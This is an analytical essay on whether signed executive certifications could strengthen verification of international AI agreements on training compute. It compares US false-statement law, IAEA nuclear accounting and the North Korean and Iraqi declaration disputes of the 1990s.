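# Signed executive certifications as evidence in international AI inspections

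## What a signed certification adds to an inspection

A certification is a signed statement by a named person that a report to an authority is true, and the law can punish that person for knowingly lying. Chief executives certify company accounts, and factory managers certify reports of what their factories discharge into rivers. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly require a named executive of each AI developer to certify the company's reports to inspectors. That executive would face prosecution for certifying a false report. No such duty is known to exist yet. Treaty inspectors mostly work without certifications of this kind, and their findings normally name a country rather than a person.

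### Declaring and comparing

Verification under most arms-control treaties starts from a declaration, a report by a state or company on its own activities, sites or materials. Inspectors from an international body (the inspectorate) then visit sites, count and measure items, read records, and compare the results with the declaration. For nuclear material, the inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Small differences are normal because every instrument has some error. A difference too large for measurement error to explain is a discrepancy, and the inspectorate asks the state for an explanation, more records or access to another building. If the answers do not resolve the discrepancy, the inspectorate reports it to a political body made up of governments, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its obligations.

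Inspectors test whether a state's declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it includes everything the state had to declare). Completeness is much harder to establish. As Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can show inspectors a team of researchers at work, but it can hardly show them that no other team exists. Verification therefore tends to start from declared sites, objects and people, about which the state has made a limited number of concrete claims, while intelligence agencies and others look for what the state left out.

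In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that sets out such a cycle for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Each state would send a technical body a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The register would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would be updated at least every 90 days. A government that doubted another's compliance would notify it, and the other would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify. If doubts remained, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could rule that a violation had occurred. The council could then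 demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which could include military strikes on AI hardware.

All of this falls on states, mostly for legal reasons. A treaty binds only the governments that join it. The operator (the company or body that runs the inspected site) is not a party, so the state answers for it. In the draft treaty, each government promises not to carry out oversized AI training itself and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The inspectorate has no police and no criminal court. The governments that oversee it can also draw inferences that a criminal court may not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, note that governments can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear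 non-proliferation. An American jury, by contrast, is not allowed to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt.

### Baseline, attribution, liability

A certification of the register by the data-centre company's chief executive adds little to the facts inspectors have. The register already contains dated figures that they can check against later evidence. This fixed set of declared facts is the baseline, and an unsigned spreadsheet provides it just as well.

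A signature establishes who made a claim, which is useful in a large organisation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A false figure about a project of that size may have passed through many people, each of whom can blame another. With a signed certification, an investigator knows whose briefings and messages to examine first, though the signatory may turn out to have known the least about the figure.

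A signed certification also adds personal liability, because an executive who knowingly signs a false one can be punished. Harack and colleagues count deterrence among the main purposes of verification, since a government is less likely to cheat if it expects inspectors to catch it. Personal liability extends that deterrence to the executive, who can go to prison, unlike a government. But it works only if a prosecutor is willing to bring the case, and the prosecutor will normally belong to the state whose company is under suspicion. If that state ordered the concealment, the executive has little to fear at home. Liability is more promising when a company has deceived its own government as well as the inspectors.

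### What turns a false statement into a crime

American law offers two models. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a person commits a crime by knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The usual maximum is five years in prison. Perjury, under § 1621, carries the same maximum, but the person must have taken an oath before someone with authority to administer it or have signed a written statement "under penalty of perjury". Section 1001 requires neither an oath nor a signature, so an unsigned false report to a federal agency can be a crime. A signature mainly helps the prosecutor prove who made the statement and, if the form carries a warning, that the signatory knew lying was an offence.

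Leaving aside the oath, a prosecutor has to establish five things:

- a statement, which the defendant made or adopted as his own;
- falsity, meaning that the statement was untrue when he made it;
- materiality, meaning that it could have influenced the authority's decision, whether or not it fooled anyone;
- knowledge, meaning that he knew it was untrue (for perjury, that he did not believe it);
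- a competent authority, meaning one that the offence covers.

The last item matters more for a treaty than it does domestically. Section 1001 protects the three branches of the United States government, and an international inspectorate belongs to none of them. A certification that a company sent directly to inspectors in Vienna or The Hague could fall outside the statute. The simple remedy is for the company to file with a national agency that passes the data on. Otherwise, legislators would have to create a new offence.

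A discrepancy between a certification and an inspection proves at most that the certification was false, and a prosecutor must also show that the executive knew it was. Suppose an executive certifies 4,000 AI chips in a hall on 1 March, and inspectors count 4,096 there on 20 March. The extra 96 fill twelve ordinary eight-chip servers, so nobody has miscounted. A lorry may have delivered them on 10 March, in which case the certification was true when the executive signed it, though the company may have broken a rule on notifying transfers (the draft treaty has one, with 14 days' notice). A clerk may have copied an old inventory, in which case the certification was false but the executive did not know. Or a manager may have told the executive about the twelve servers, and the two of them agreed to leave them out. Only the last is a crime, but the inspectors' count is the same in all three cases,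 and the state owes the inspectorate an explanation in each.

### The sentence the executive signs

What inspectors can conclude from a discrepancy also depends on how the certification is worded. If an agreement forbids training runs (the computations that produce or modify an AI model) that use more than N arithmetic operations, an executive might certify "we comply", "to my knowledge we comply", or "no run exceeded N operations between these dates".

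"We comply" is a legal conclusion, and whether it is true depends on how the treaty defines its terms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run to include later adjustment of an existing model, and it counts operations in either a standard 16-bit format or the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. A company that left out an adjustment job may have lied, or may have misread the treaty. The inspectorate can still raise the omission with the state, which is responsible for compliance however the company read the rule. The statement is weak evidence against the executive who signed it, because he can argue that he held a different and defensible reading, and American courts are reluctant to uphold false-statement convictions that rest on seriously ambiguous language.

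"To my knowledge we comply" is a claim about what the executive knows. It commits the state to nothing, and an inspector who finds an undeclared run has not shown that the statement was false. That would take evidence of what the executive knew, so the statement is nearly useless to inspectors and gives the executive a reason not to ask questions. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but someone has to prove the avoidance. American water-pollution permits partly address this problem. Before the words "knowledge and belief", the signatory certifies that the report was prepared under a system for having qualified staff gather the data, and that he has asked the people responsible. An executive who never asked has therefore signed a false statement about his own conduct.

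Inspectors can test "No run exceeded N operations between these dates" against the operator and the state by measurement, without inquiring into anyone's thoughts. A prosecutor can use the same result against the executive once there is evidence of the executive's knowledge. It is the only one of the three sentences that works well in both proceedings. It is still a negative claim, so it has the completeness problems that Harack and colleagues describe, but it is easier to test if it lists the sites it covers. The size of those sites matters too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running efficiently, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which their treaty bans training. For a cluster that small, an accurate chip count is almost enough to confirm a one-year certification. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would reach that level in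 little more than a day, so inspectors at a large site also need records of what the chips were doing.

Precise wording also leaves room for answers that are literally true but misleading, as in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one. He had also had a personal account, but the Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the questioner should have pressed him. An executive whose engineers had split one forbidden job into two runs of 0.6N operations could likewise truthfully certify that no run exceeded N. Whoever drafts the form has to define a run so that the two halves count together.

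### Who could contradict it

Inspectors are the most familiar source of contrary evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe inspectors who check chip identifiers against the declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs for unlicensed work. They also note that a country could hide hardware or doctor logs. Hardware telemetry would consist of power readings, network traffic or the logs themselves, collected by equipment in or near the chips. It can be recorded even when no inspector is present, but devices outside the chip have to infer what happened inside it. Baker and colleagues expect them to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

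Power readings and chip counts can help show that a declaration is false, but they cannot show what an executive had heard from his staff. An insider report might, if it comes from the engineer who briefed him. An insider is therefore one source among several for a finding against a state, but a case against a person may depend entirely on the insider's testimony. Insider evidence is also the hardest to count on. Harack and colleagues see severe limits to interviews and whistleblowing when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or staff a secret project only with people it trusts. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially view some of what their employer has claimed. People cannot report a declaration as false if they have never seen it. If the claim also carried an executive's name, an employee who had told that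 executive otherwise would recognise both the falsehood and the person responsible.

### What the AI proposals ask for

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on declarations and on people as witnesses, but they make little use of people as signatories. None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list is a personal certification, although whistleblowing is among them and their inspections of AI developers include interviews with key staff. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, built around a division between declared (self-reported) and undeclared computing. Three of the layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work, and the other three are technical monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that each data centre keep a registry of its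 chips' activities and let others verify it. The data centre itself would then argue that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to permit a violation.

These authors mostly asked whether states could detect cheating. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to later work, and Scher and Thiergart put it outside their scope, so their omission of signed certifications doesn't suggest that they considered and rejected the idea.

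The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further into enforcement and comes closest to requiring signed certifications. It lists operators' declarations of what their chips are running among the possible means of verification, and the technical body could rerun the declared work to check them. It protects whistleblowers who report the "falsification of declarations", which shows that the drafters expected some false declarations. It also obliges states to penalise individual researchers for doing forbidden research, but nothing in Articles II to XIV requires a named executive to vouch for a declaration or makes a false one a personal crime. The draft does require written approval before training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations start, but that approval comes from the American and Chinese inspectors on site.

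## Nuclear material accounts and North Korea's 1992 declaration

Nuclear safeguards are the system of declarations, measurements and visits the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Plant operators supply the figures, and the state reports them to the IAEA. In 1992 inspectors needed only about two months to find that North Korea's first declaration did not match the evidence at its plant, but they never established what the declaration had left out.

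### From a plant's books to the state's report

An operator keeps accounts of nuclear material much as a bank does of money, but the material has to be weighed or analysed. The operator divides a plant into one or more material balance areas, with boundaries where staff can measure whatever enters or leaves. For each area it keeps accounting records of the weight, composition and date of every batch that moves. It also keeps operating records, which include the calibration of tanks and instruments and the results of sampling. North Korea's safeguards agreement, an annex to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), requires both sets of records to be kept for at least five years.

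The operator prepares reports from these records and sends them to a national authority, which forwards them to the IAEA in Vienna. The initial report covers all the nuclear material in the state. The IAEA's guidance for states (2016) describes the later reports. One covers changes in stock and is typically sent within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. Another gives the material balance after each physical stocktaking, with a list of every batch. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and with their own measurements.

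The operator's ledger, the state's report and the inspectors' results each give the weight of a batch, and where they differ is a clue to who changed the figure. If the ledger has 2.0 kg and the report has 2.4 kg, somebody changed the number after the plant recorded it. If both have 2.4 kg and the inspectors measure 2.0 kg, the mistake or lie probably began at the plant.

Legally, however, all the reported figures are the state's. Articles 59 to 69 of the agreement oblige North Korea to provide the reports but do not require a named person to sign them. They also allow the state to correct a report, so a clerical error need not become a dispute between governments.

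### Material unaccounted for

At each stocktaking, the operator works out how much material an area should contain and subtracts what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 50.0 kg, ships 48.0 kg and then measures 101.2 kg in stock. According to the books it should have 102.0 kg:

100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

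Whether 0.8 kg is a lot depends on how accurately the plant can measure. All four figures contain some error. Their combined error is expressed as the standard deviation of the balance, which is roughly the gap that error alone would typically produce. If the standard deviation is 0.25 kg, the missing 0.8 kg is 3.2 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,500 balances. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, use an alarm threshold of about three standard deviations for the IAEA's checks on operators' figures. By that standard, someone has to explain the missing 0.8 kg.

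Unaccounted-for material may have an innocent explanation, such as plutonium stuck inside pipes, a number copied wrongly, or an accident. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) advises states to expect a nonzero figure wherever a plant handles material in bulk, such as powder or liquid. A store of separate, countable items should normally have nothing unaccounted for. The figure can be negative when the operator finds more material than the records show. The IAEA treats it as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, which falls well short of evidence that anyone diverted it.

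The threshold for concern about a weapon is higher. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, about as much as a state might need for a first bomb. According to Burr and colleagues, to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of that size while limiting false alarms to 5%, the standard deviation can be no more than 8 divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kg. The 3.3 is the sum of two equal distances, because the alarm has to be about 1.65 standard deviations above zero to limit false alarms to 5%, and the true loss has to be another 1.65 above the alarm to trigger it 95% of the time. The plant in the example meets this requirement easily, but a very large one might not, since an error of 0.5% on 2,000 kg is 10 kg.

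### An operator that balances its books to zero

Every number in that calculation came from the operator. If the operator has removed 0.8 kg, it can enter the closing stock as 102.0 kg instead of 101.2 kg, and the account will show nothing missing. Understating a receipt or overstating the plutonium in a waste shipment would have the same effect. A balance of zero is therefore no evidence of honesty, and a series of exact zeros from a bulk plant should make an inspector suspicious.

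Inspectors deal with this by remeasuring some of the items themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, presents this comparison as a protection against false accounts that conceal a loss ("MUF" stands for "material unaccounted for"). Suppose the closing stock is in 50 cans, the operator has declared 2.04 kg in each, and the inspectors measure 25 of them. Someone could have taken the 0.8 kg in two obvious ways.

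The operator could have taken all of it from one can. That can would be 39% short, and an inspector who measured it would notice, but there is only an even chance that it is among the 25 cans measured. Or the operator could have taken 16 g from every can. Each would then be 0.8% short, which is less than the random error of a single comparison if that error is about 1%, so no single measurement would raise an alarm.

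To catch the second method, inspectors look at the average. They take the mean difference between the operator's figure (O) and the inspector's (I) for the n cans measured, and multiply it by the total number of cans, N:

D = N × Σ(O − I) / n

In this case D is 50 × 0.016 kg, or 0.8 kg. Random errors partly cancel over 25 cans and leave D with a standard deviation of about 0.2 kg, so the shortfall is now four standard deviations and hard to miss. The operator's books had a gap of zero, which the inspectors' measurements correct to 0.8 kg.

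Random errors cancel, but a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time. If a 0.5% error affects all the readings, the standard deviation of D rises to about 0.55 kg, and 0.8 kg no longer triggers an alarm. Measuring the other 25 cans would hardly help, because extra measurements do not reduce an error that all of them share, as Burr and colleagues show.

A defence lawyer would have more grounds to challenge the inspectors' measurements. Inspectors have to estimate the size of measurement errors from earlier inspections, and in simulations by Burr and colleagues, an estimate from only four earlier pairs of measurements was too uncertain to be much use. The operator's figure, often from chemical analysis, is also usually more precise than the inspector's, which often comes from radiation detected outside the container. The IAEA can still report its findings, because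 Article 30 only requires it to state how much material is unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. A prosecutor who wanted to prove a particular figure false would need stronger evidence.

### Material that was never in the books

All these tests start from a declared opening stock. If a state omits 5 kg of plutonium from its initial report and from every later one, the 5 kg never enters the formula, and the accounts can balance for years.

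Under Article 2 of North Korea's agreement, the IAEA has to ensure that safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Its inspectors therefore had to, in the IAEA's terms, "verify" that the initial report was correct and, more cautiously, "assess" whether it was complete. The IAEA gave more weight to completeness after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme in 1991.

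An omission also affects where inspectors can go. Article 76 first gives them access to places where the initial report, or inspections connected with it, indicate nuclear material. Later, routine inspections take place only at agreed points. A state that leaves a building out of its declaration therefore keeps it out of the inspectors' ordinary reach. To gain access, the IAEA can request a special inspection when it considers the state's information inadequate for the IAEA to do its job.

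### One campaign in 1990

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May. The disputed entry concerned the Radiochemical Laboratory, an unfinished reprocessing plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

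*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount of plutonium at about 100 g, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korean officials said it came from a few damaged fuel rods out of a small reactor nearby, and that the plant had run only one reprocessing campaign, in 1990. They also disclosed that their scientists had separated some grams of plutonium in another laboratory in 1975, using fuel from a Russian-supplied research reactor.

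Inspectors started work in May. They took samples of the separated plutonium, of residues in the equipment and of the waste. Plant staff were willing to help but had no easy way to reach the most radioactive waste, and North Korean officials later said that some operators had received excessive doses of radiation in the process. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples. In July the results began to conflict with the declaration.

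Some of the conflict was over dates. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two indicates when the plutonium was purified. There are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years, and about 16 after three. Inspectors had wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled freshly purified plutonium. According to Albright, the americium on the wipes suggested separate purification efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

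The composition of the plutonium did not match North Korea's declaration either. When a plant reprocesses a batch of fuel, most of the plutonium goes into the product and traces remain in the waste and on the equipment. All of it should contain the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241, because it comes from the same fuel. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had presented, so the plant had apparently processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again pointed to more plutonium than the declared 100 g.

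North Korea responded that waste from the 1975 work had become mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed properly for variations in irradiation within the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies would be resolved if North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor was true. But the country produced few operating records to support that account. Old waste is also a poor explanation for residues inside the glove boxes, because the 1975 work took place in a different building, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) dates the start of construction at the Radiochemical Laboratory to around 1987.

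### Grams or kilograms

The samples were good evidence that North Korea had done more reprocessing than it had declared, but they gave little indication of how much more. The proportions of plutonium isotopes are the same in a milligram as in a kilogram, so inspectors cannot tell from a wipe of a glove box how much material once passed through it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes environmental sampling as a means of revealing past and current activities, which is different from measuring a stock that inspectors have never seen.

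Albright describes two scenarios that the inspectors considered, both compatible with the laboratory results. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had admitted, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have taken additional rods from the larger reactor (25 megawatts thermal, according to Albright) and separated several kilograms. At a meeting in January 1993, IAEA officials told the North Koreans that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

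Albright, drawing on intelligence as well as inspections, thought that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He also warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the stock.

Inspectors could have narrowed the range with records of the reactor's operation, which would have helped to show how much fuel had left it and when. They could also have examined the waste, since reprocessing enough fuel to yield several kilograms of plutonium leaves far more of it than reprocessing a few damaged rods. The IAEA asked for the records and for access to places where it suspected the waste might be.

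### Two suspected waste sites and the intelligence about them

In September 1992 North Korea allowed brief visits to two sites at Yongbyon. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, officials saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory.

American satellite photographs suggested that the building had a hidden floor. In Albright's description, early pictures show two storeys, and later ones show earth pushed up around the lower storey. They also show trenches between the building and the laboratory, possibly for pipes. Photographs of a nearby site first show a concrete structure with round and square holes, a layout typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, and later show a landscaped mound. The waste site that North Korea had declared in the same area was new and hardly used. An American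 official told Albright that the camouflage had gone up shortly before IAEA inspections began.

The IAEA wanted to take samples from the lower floor of the building and to visit the second site. It raised the matter with the North Korean Minister of Atomic Energy, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna around the start of December, and again through cables and a visit to North Korea in January. The IAEA recorded that North Korea refused on the grounds that the sites were military and had no connection with nuclear work, and that the request relied on information from a third party.

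North Korea later explained the second objection in a government statement. It claimed that the United States, which it called a hostile power, had fabricated the intelligence, that an inspection would legitimise American spying, and that Washington would go on to demand access to one military site after another. The objection has some merit. A government accused on the basis of an adversary's photographs can seldom verify where they came from. And if any tip were enough to get inspectors into a building, a state with good satellites could use them to look inside its enemies' bases.

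The IAEA replied that its doubts had begun when samples its inspectors took at a plant North Korea had declared gave results that conflicted with what North Korea had told them. It argued that because its own evidence had cast doubt on the completeness of the initial report, it could not ignore information about two sites that might resolve the question. It also rejected the idea that military control exempted a site from inspection, but assured North Korea that it had no interest in non-nuclear military matters. Director General Hans Blix later offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

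On this point the IAEA had the better case. According to Albright, the intelligence arrived in the autumn of 1992, some months after the laboratory results had started to cause concern. The agreement also does not require the IAEA to prove that a suspicious building contains anything. Under Article 73(b), the IAEA need only consider the state's own information inadequate. The satellite photographs helped inspectors decide where to look, but the IAEA would have had reason to look without them. Its reply would have been much weaker if the samples had matched the declaration and the photographs had been its only evidence.

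### The special-inspection request and the finding of April 1993

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. He asked for historical operating records, information on waste and its disposal, and access to the two sites, and he attached a list of the main inconsistencies. Choi came to Vienna with experts on 20 and 21 February, but the talks made no meaningful progress. On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors declared the access "essential and urgent". Under Article 18, that finding allows the Board to call on a state to act without waiting for a dispute to be settled.

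On 10 March Choi wrote that a joint American and South Korean military exercise had put North Korea in a state of "semi-war" and that it therefore could not consider receiving inspectors. Two days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Blix pointed out that withdrawal would take three months and that the safeguards agreement applied in the meantime. On 16 March Choi refused to admit any inspection teams.

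On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with the agreement and reported this to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. Blix's report to the Board attributed the non-compliance to the refusal of access, citing the articles on cooperation, ad hoc inspections and special inspections. The Board did not formally find that the declaration of 4 May was false. A state can violate an inspection agreement just by refusing access, but a court trying somebody for making a false declaration would still have needed proof that it was false.

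North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but still did not allow the special inspection. In the spring of 1994 it prepared to unload the small reactor, and the IAEA asked to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core. Measuring them would have shown whether this was the reactor's original fuel from 1986, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement for fuel that had already gone to the reprocessing plant. According to Albright, North Korea worked around the clock, using a fast unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told which position each rod had come from. The IAEA declined, and on 2 June it announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

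Later talks did not resolve the dispute. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that verifying the 1992 report would take three to four years with full cooperation. North Korea refused to discuss a programme for this work, and at the end of 2002 it ordered the inspectors out. The IAEA concluded that it had never been able to verify that the report was correct and complete.

### What a signature could have changed

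North Korea's declaration was useful to the inspectors even though much of it was probably untrue. Many reprocessing plants operate for years, so finding plutonium of three different ages in one is not suspicious in itself. It was a discrepancy here because North Korea had declared a single campaign, in one year, using fuel with a stated history. The inspectors could test those details whether or not anyone had signed the declaration. If North Korea had declared only "100 g of plutonium", they would have had far less to test.

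Choi signed the letters in which North Korea dismissed the inconsistencies and refused the inspections. His signature showed who spoke for North Korea, but he was a minister presenting his government's position, and that government was very unlikely to prosecute him for doing so.

Suppose instead that the director of the Radiochemical Laboratory had certified, under a North Korean criminal law, that the plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. A prosecutor could have used that statement more easily than a claim about the total stock, because the americium results contradicted it directly. Nobody would have had to establish whether grams or kilograms were missing. It would also have been fairly easy to show that the director knew the statement was false. He could plausibly have overlooked a 0.8 kg gap in a balance made up of hundreds of measurements, but he could hardly have missed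 two extra campaigns in his own plant.

The inspectors would still have been unable to enter the building, since only the state could let them in. If the director had been ordered to leave out the other campaigns, he would have had as little to fear from a prosecutor as Choi did.

A criminal penalty might even have made the discrepancy harder to resolve. Under Article 63, North Korea could have sent the IAEA a corrected report listing three campaigns. But a director who had certified the first version would have had good reason to oppose the correction, because it would have come close to admitting a crime. A law on false certifications would need to give people a safe way to correct them, at least before inspectors find the error.

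If an operator records a closing stock of 102.0 kg instead of 101.2 kg without its government's knowledge, however, the state has its own reasons to find out who did it, since someone may have stolen plutonium. Under Article 81, the IAEA's criteria for deciding how intensively to inspect a facility include how far operators are independent of the state's accounting system.

Article 90 requires the IAEA to inform the inspected state of its results, so the government could pass them to its own prosecutor. But Article 5 bars the IAEA from giving information from its inspections to any other state, organisation or person, except for what its Board and staff need. A foreign prosecutor with jurisdiction over the plant's director would have had to build the case without the IAEA's files.

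## Iraq's weapons declarations, 1991–2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq lied in its declarations for years. By 2002 its main claim, that it had no such weapons left, was true, but Iraq could no longer prove it.

### Full, final and complete

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire and gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of all its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and the facilities that made them. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declaration and destroy the weapons or watch Iraq destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear material. The embargo on Iraqi oil and other exports would end only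 when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed these steps, so unanswered questions cost Iraq export income whether or not it had anything to hide.

Within months the Council condemned Iraq for violating these terms. In August 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's weapons programmes, including their history, as well as its weapons. Iraq also had to answer inspectors' questions promptly and stop hiding, moving or destroying anything connected with the programmes. To decide what to monitor in future, UNSCOM needed to know which techniques Iraq had mastered and how it had bought its equipment.

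Iraq called three successive disclosures of its biological work "full, final and complete". It submitted the first in May 1992, the second in March 1995 and the third in August 1995, and withdrew the third after thirteen days.

### Comparing one version with the next

UNSCOM compared each version of Iraq's declarations with earlier ones, with information from foreign suppliers and with what its own teams found. An April 1995 report (UNSCOM, 1995) described four filling machines, which can load bacteria into weapons. Iraq admitted buying them only when UNSCOM produced evidence, and then claimed that wartime bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak, a military research site. This contradicted Iraq's earlier declaration that it had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing started and had lost none of it there.

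Such a contradiction shows that at least one version is false, but not which one, or whether somebody lied or misremembered. Under U.S. law (18 U.S.C. § 1623), if a witness in court proceedings makes two sworn statements that cannot both be true, the prosecutor need not prove which is false, though the witness can still argue that he believed each one when he made it. This rule does not cover reports filed with an agency, so legislators would have to write a similar one if they wanted to use contradictions between successive AI certifications against a signatory.

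Comparison also worked across different kinds of weapon. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's October report, gives two examples. Iraq declared in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles the previous summer, but the true number was 83. Iraq had to account for every missile it had bought, and UNSCOM concluded that it had added the extra six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build missiles of its own. Later, when Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had already declared the same munitions as chemical ones, so its chemical accounts were wrong.

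Iraq also learned from these confrontations, and for the most part it admitted only what UNSCOM could already prove. In September 1995 a chemical team gave Iraq some examples of errors in its latest chemical declaration, and in October Iraq returned revised chapters that addressed only those examples. Inspectors who reveal all their evidence at once show the other side how much it has to admit, so it makes sense for them to hold some back until they receive the next declaration.

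### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq acknowledged that in 1988 one of its purchasing agencies had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital diagnostic tests.

According to Iraq's figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of bacterial growth medium a year. At that rate, the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Hospitals normally receive it in packages of up to 1 kg because it spoils soon after opening, but this consignment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It lacked the types hospitals used most but included types suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. Iraq said the shipment was a single purchasing mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

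UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of growth medium still in store. Iraq claimed to have sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the medium and the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs, although plenty remained in store. Iraq presented documents to prove that its health ministry had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

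Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a size that disperses well in a weapon. It had built a large plant at Al Hakam, supposedly to make animal feed, with elaborate air filters on a building that Iraq described as an animal house. It had also falsified the end-user certificate for one of the plant's fermenters. An end-user certificate is an importer's statement to a foreign government about where goods will go, and this one named another site and another organisation. Because the claim concerned one machine at one address, it was easy to disprove once the fermenter turned up at Al Hakam.

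UNSCOM concluded in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought materials to make biological weapons and had used some of them for that purpose. It did not claim to know how much agent Iraq had made or whether any had been put into bombs. The inspectors had been less alert earlier. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes a 1994 report that judged Al Hakam unfit for weapons production and predicted that only technical oversights remained to be discovered.

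According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with this evidence in February 1995. Iraq denied everything, and in March it repeated its earlier position that ten people had done a little defensive research. In a short oral presentation on 1 July, Iraqi officials admitted to an offensive programme and large-scale production of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied having put them into weapons.

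Iraq repeated that denial in the written disclosure it submitted on 4 August, even though an UNSCOM team had reviewed a draft and strongly advised against submitting it. The team suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium. Figures adjusted this way will balance, just as a plutonium plant's books will balance if the operator enters whatever closing stock is needed.

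### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods. On 7 August 1995 he left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Iraq had admitted the existence of its biological programme five weeks earlier, under pressure from the evidence on the growth medium and other purchases, although popular accounts often credit Kamel with exposing it.

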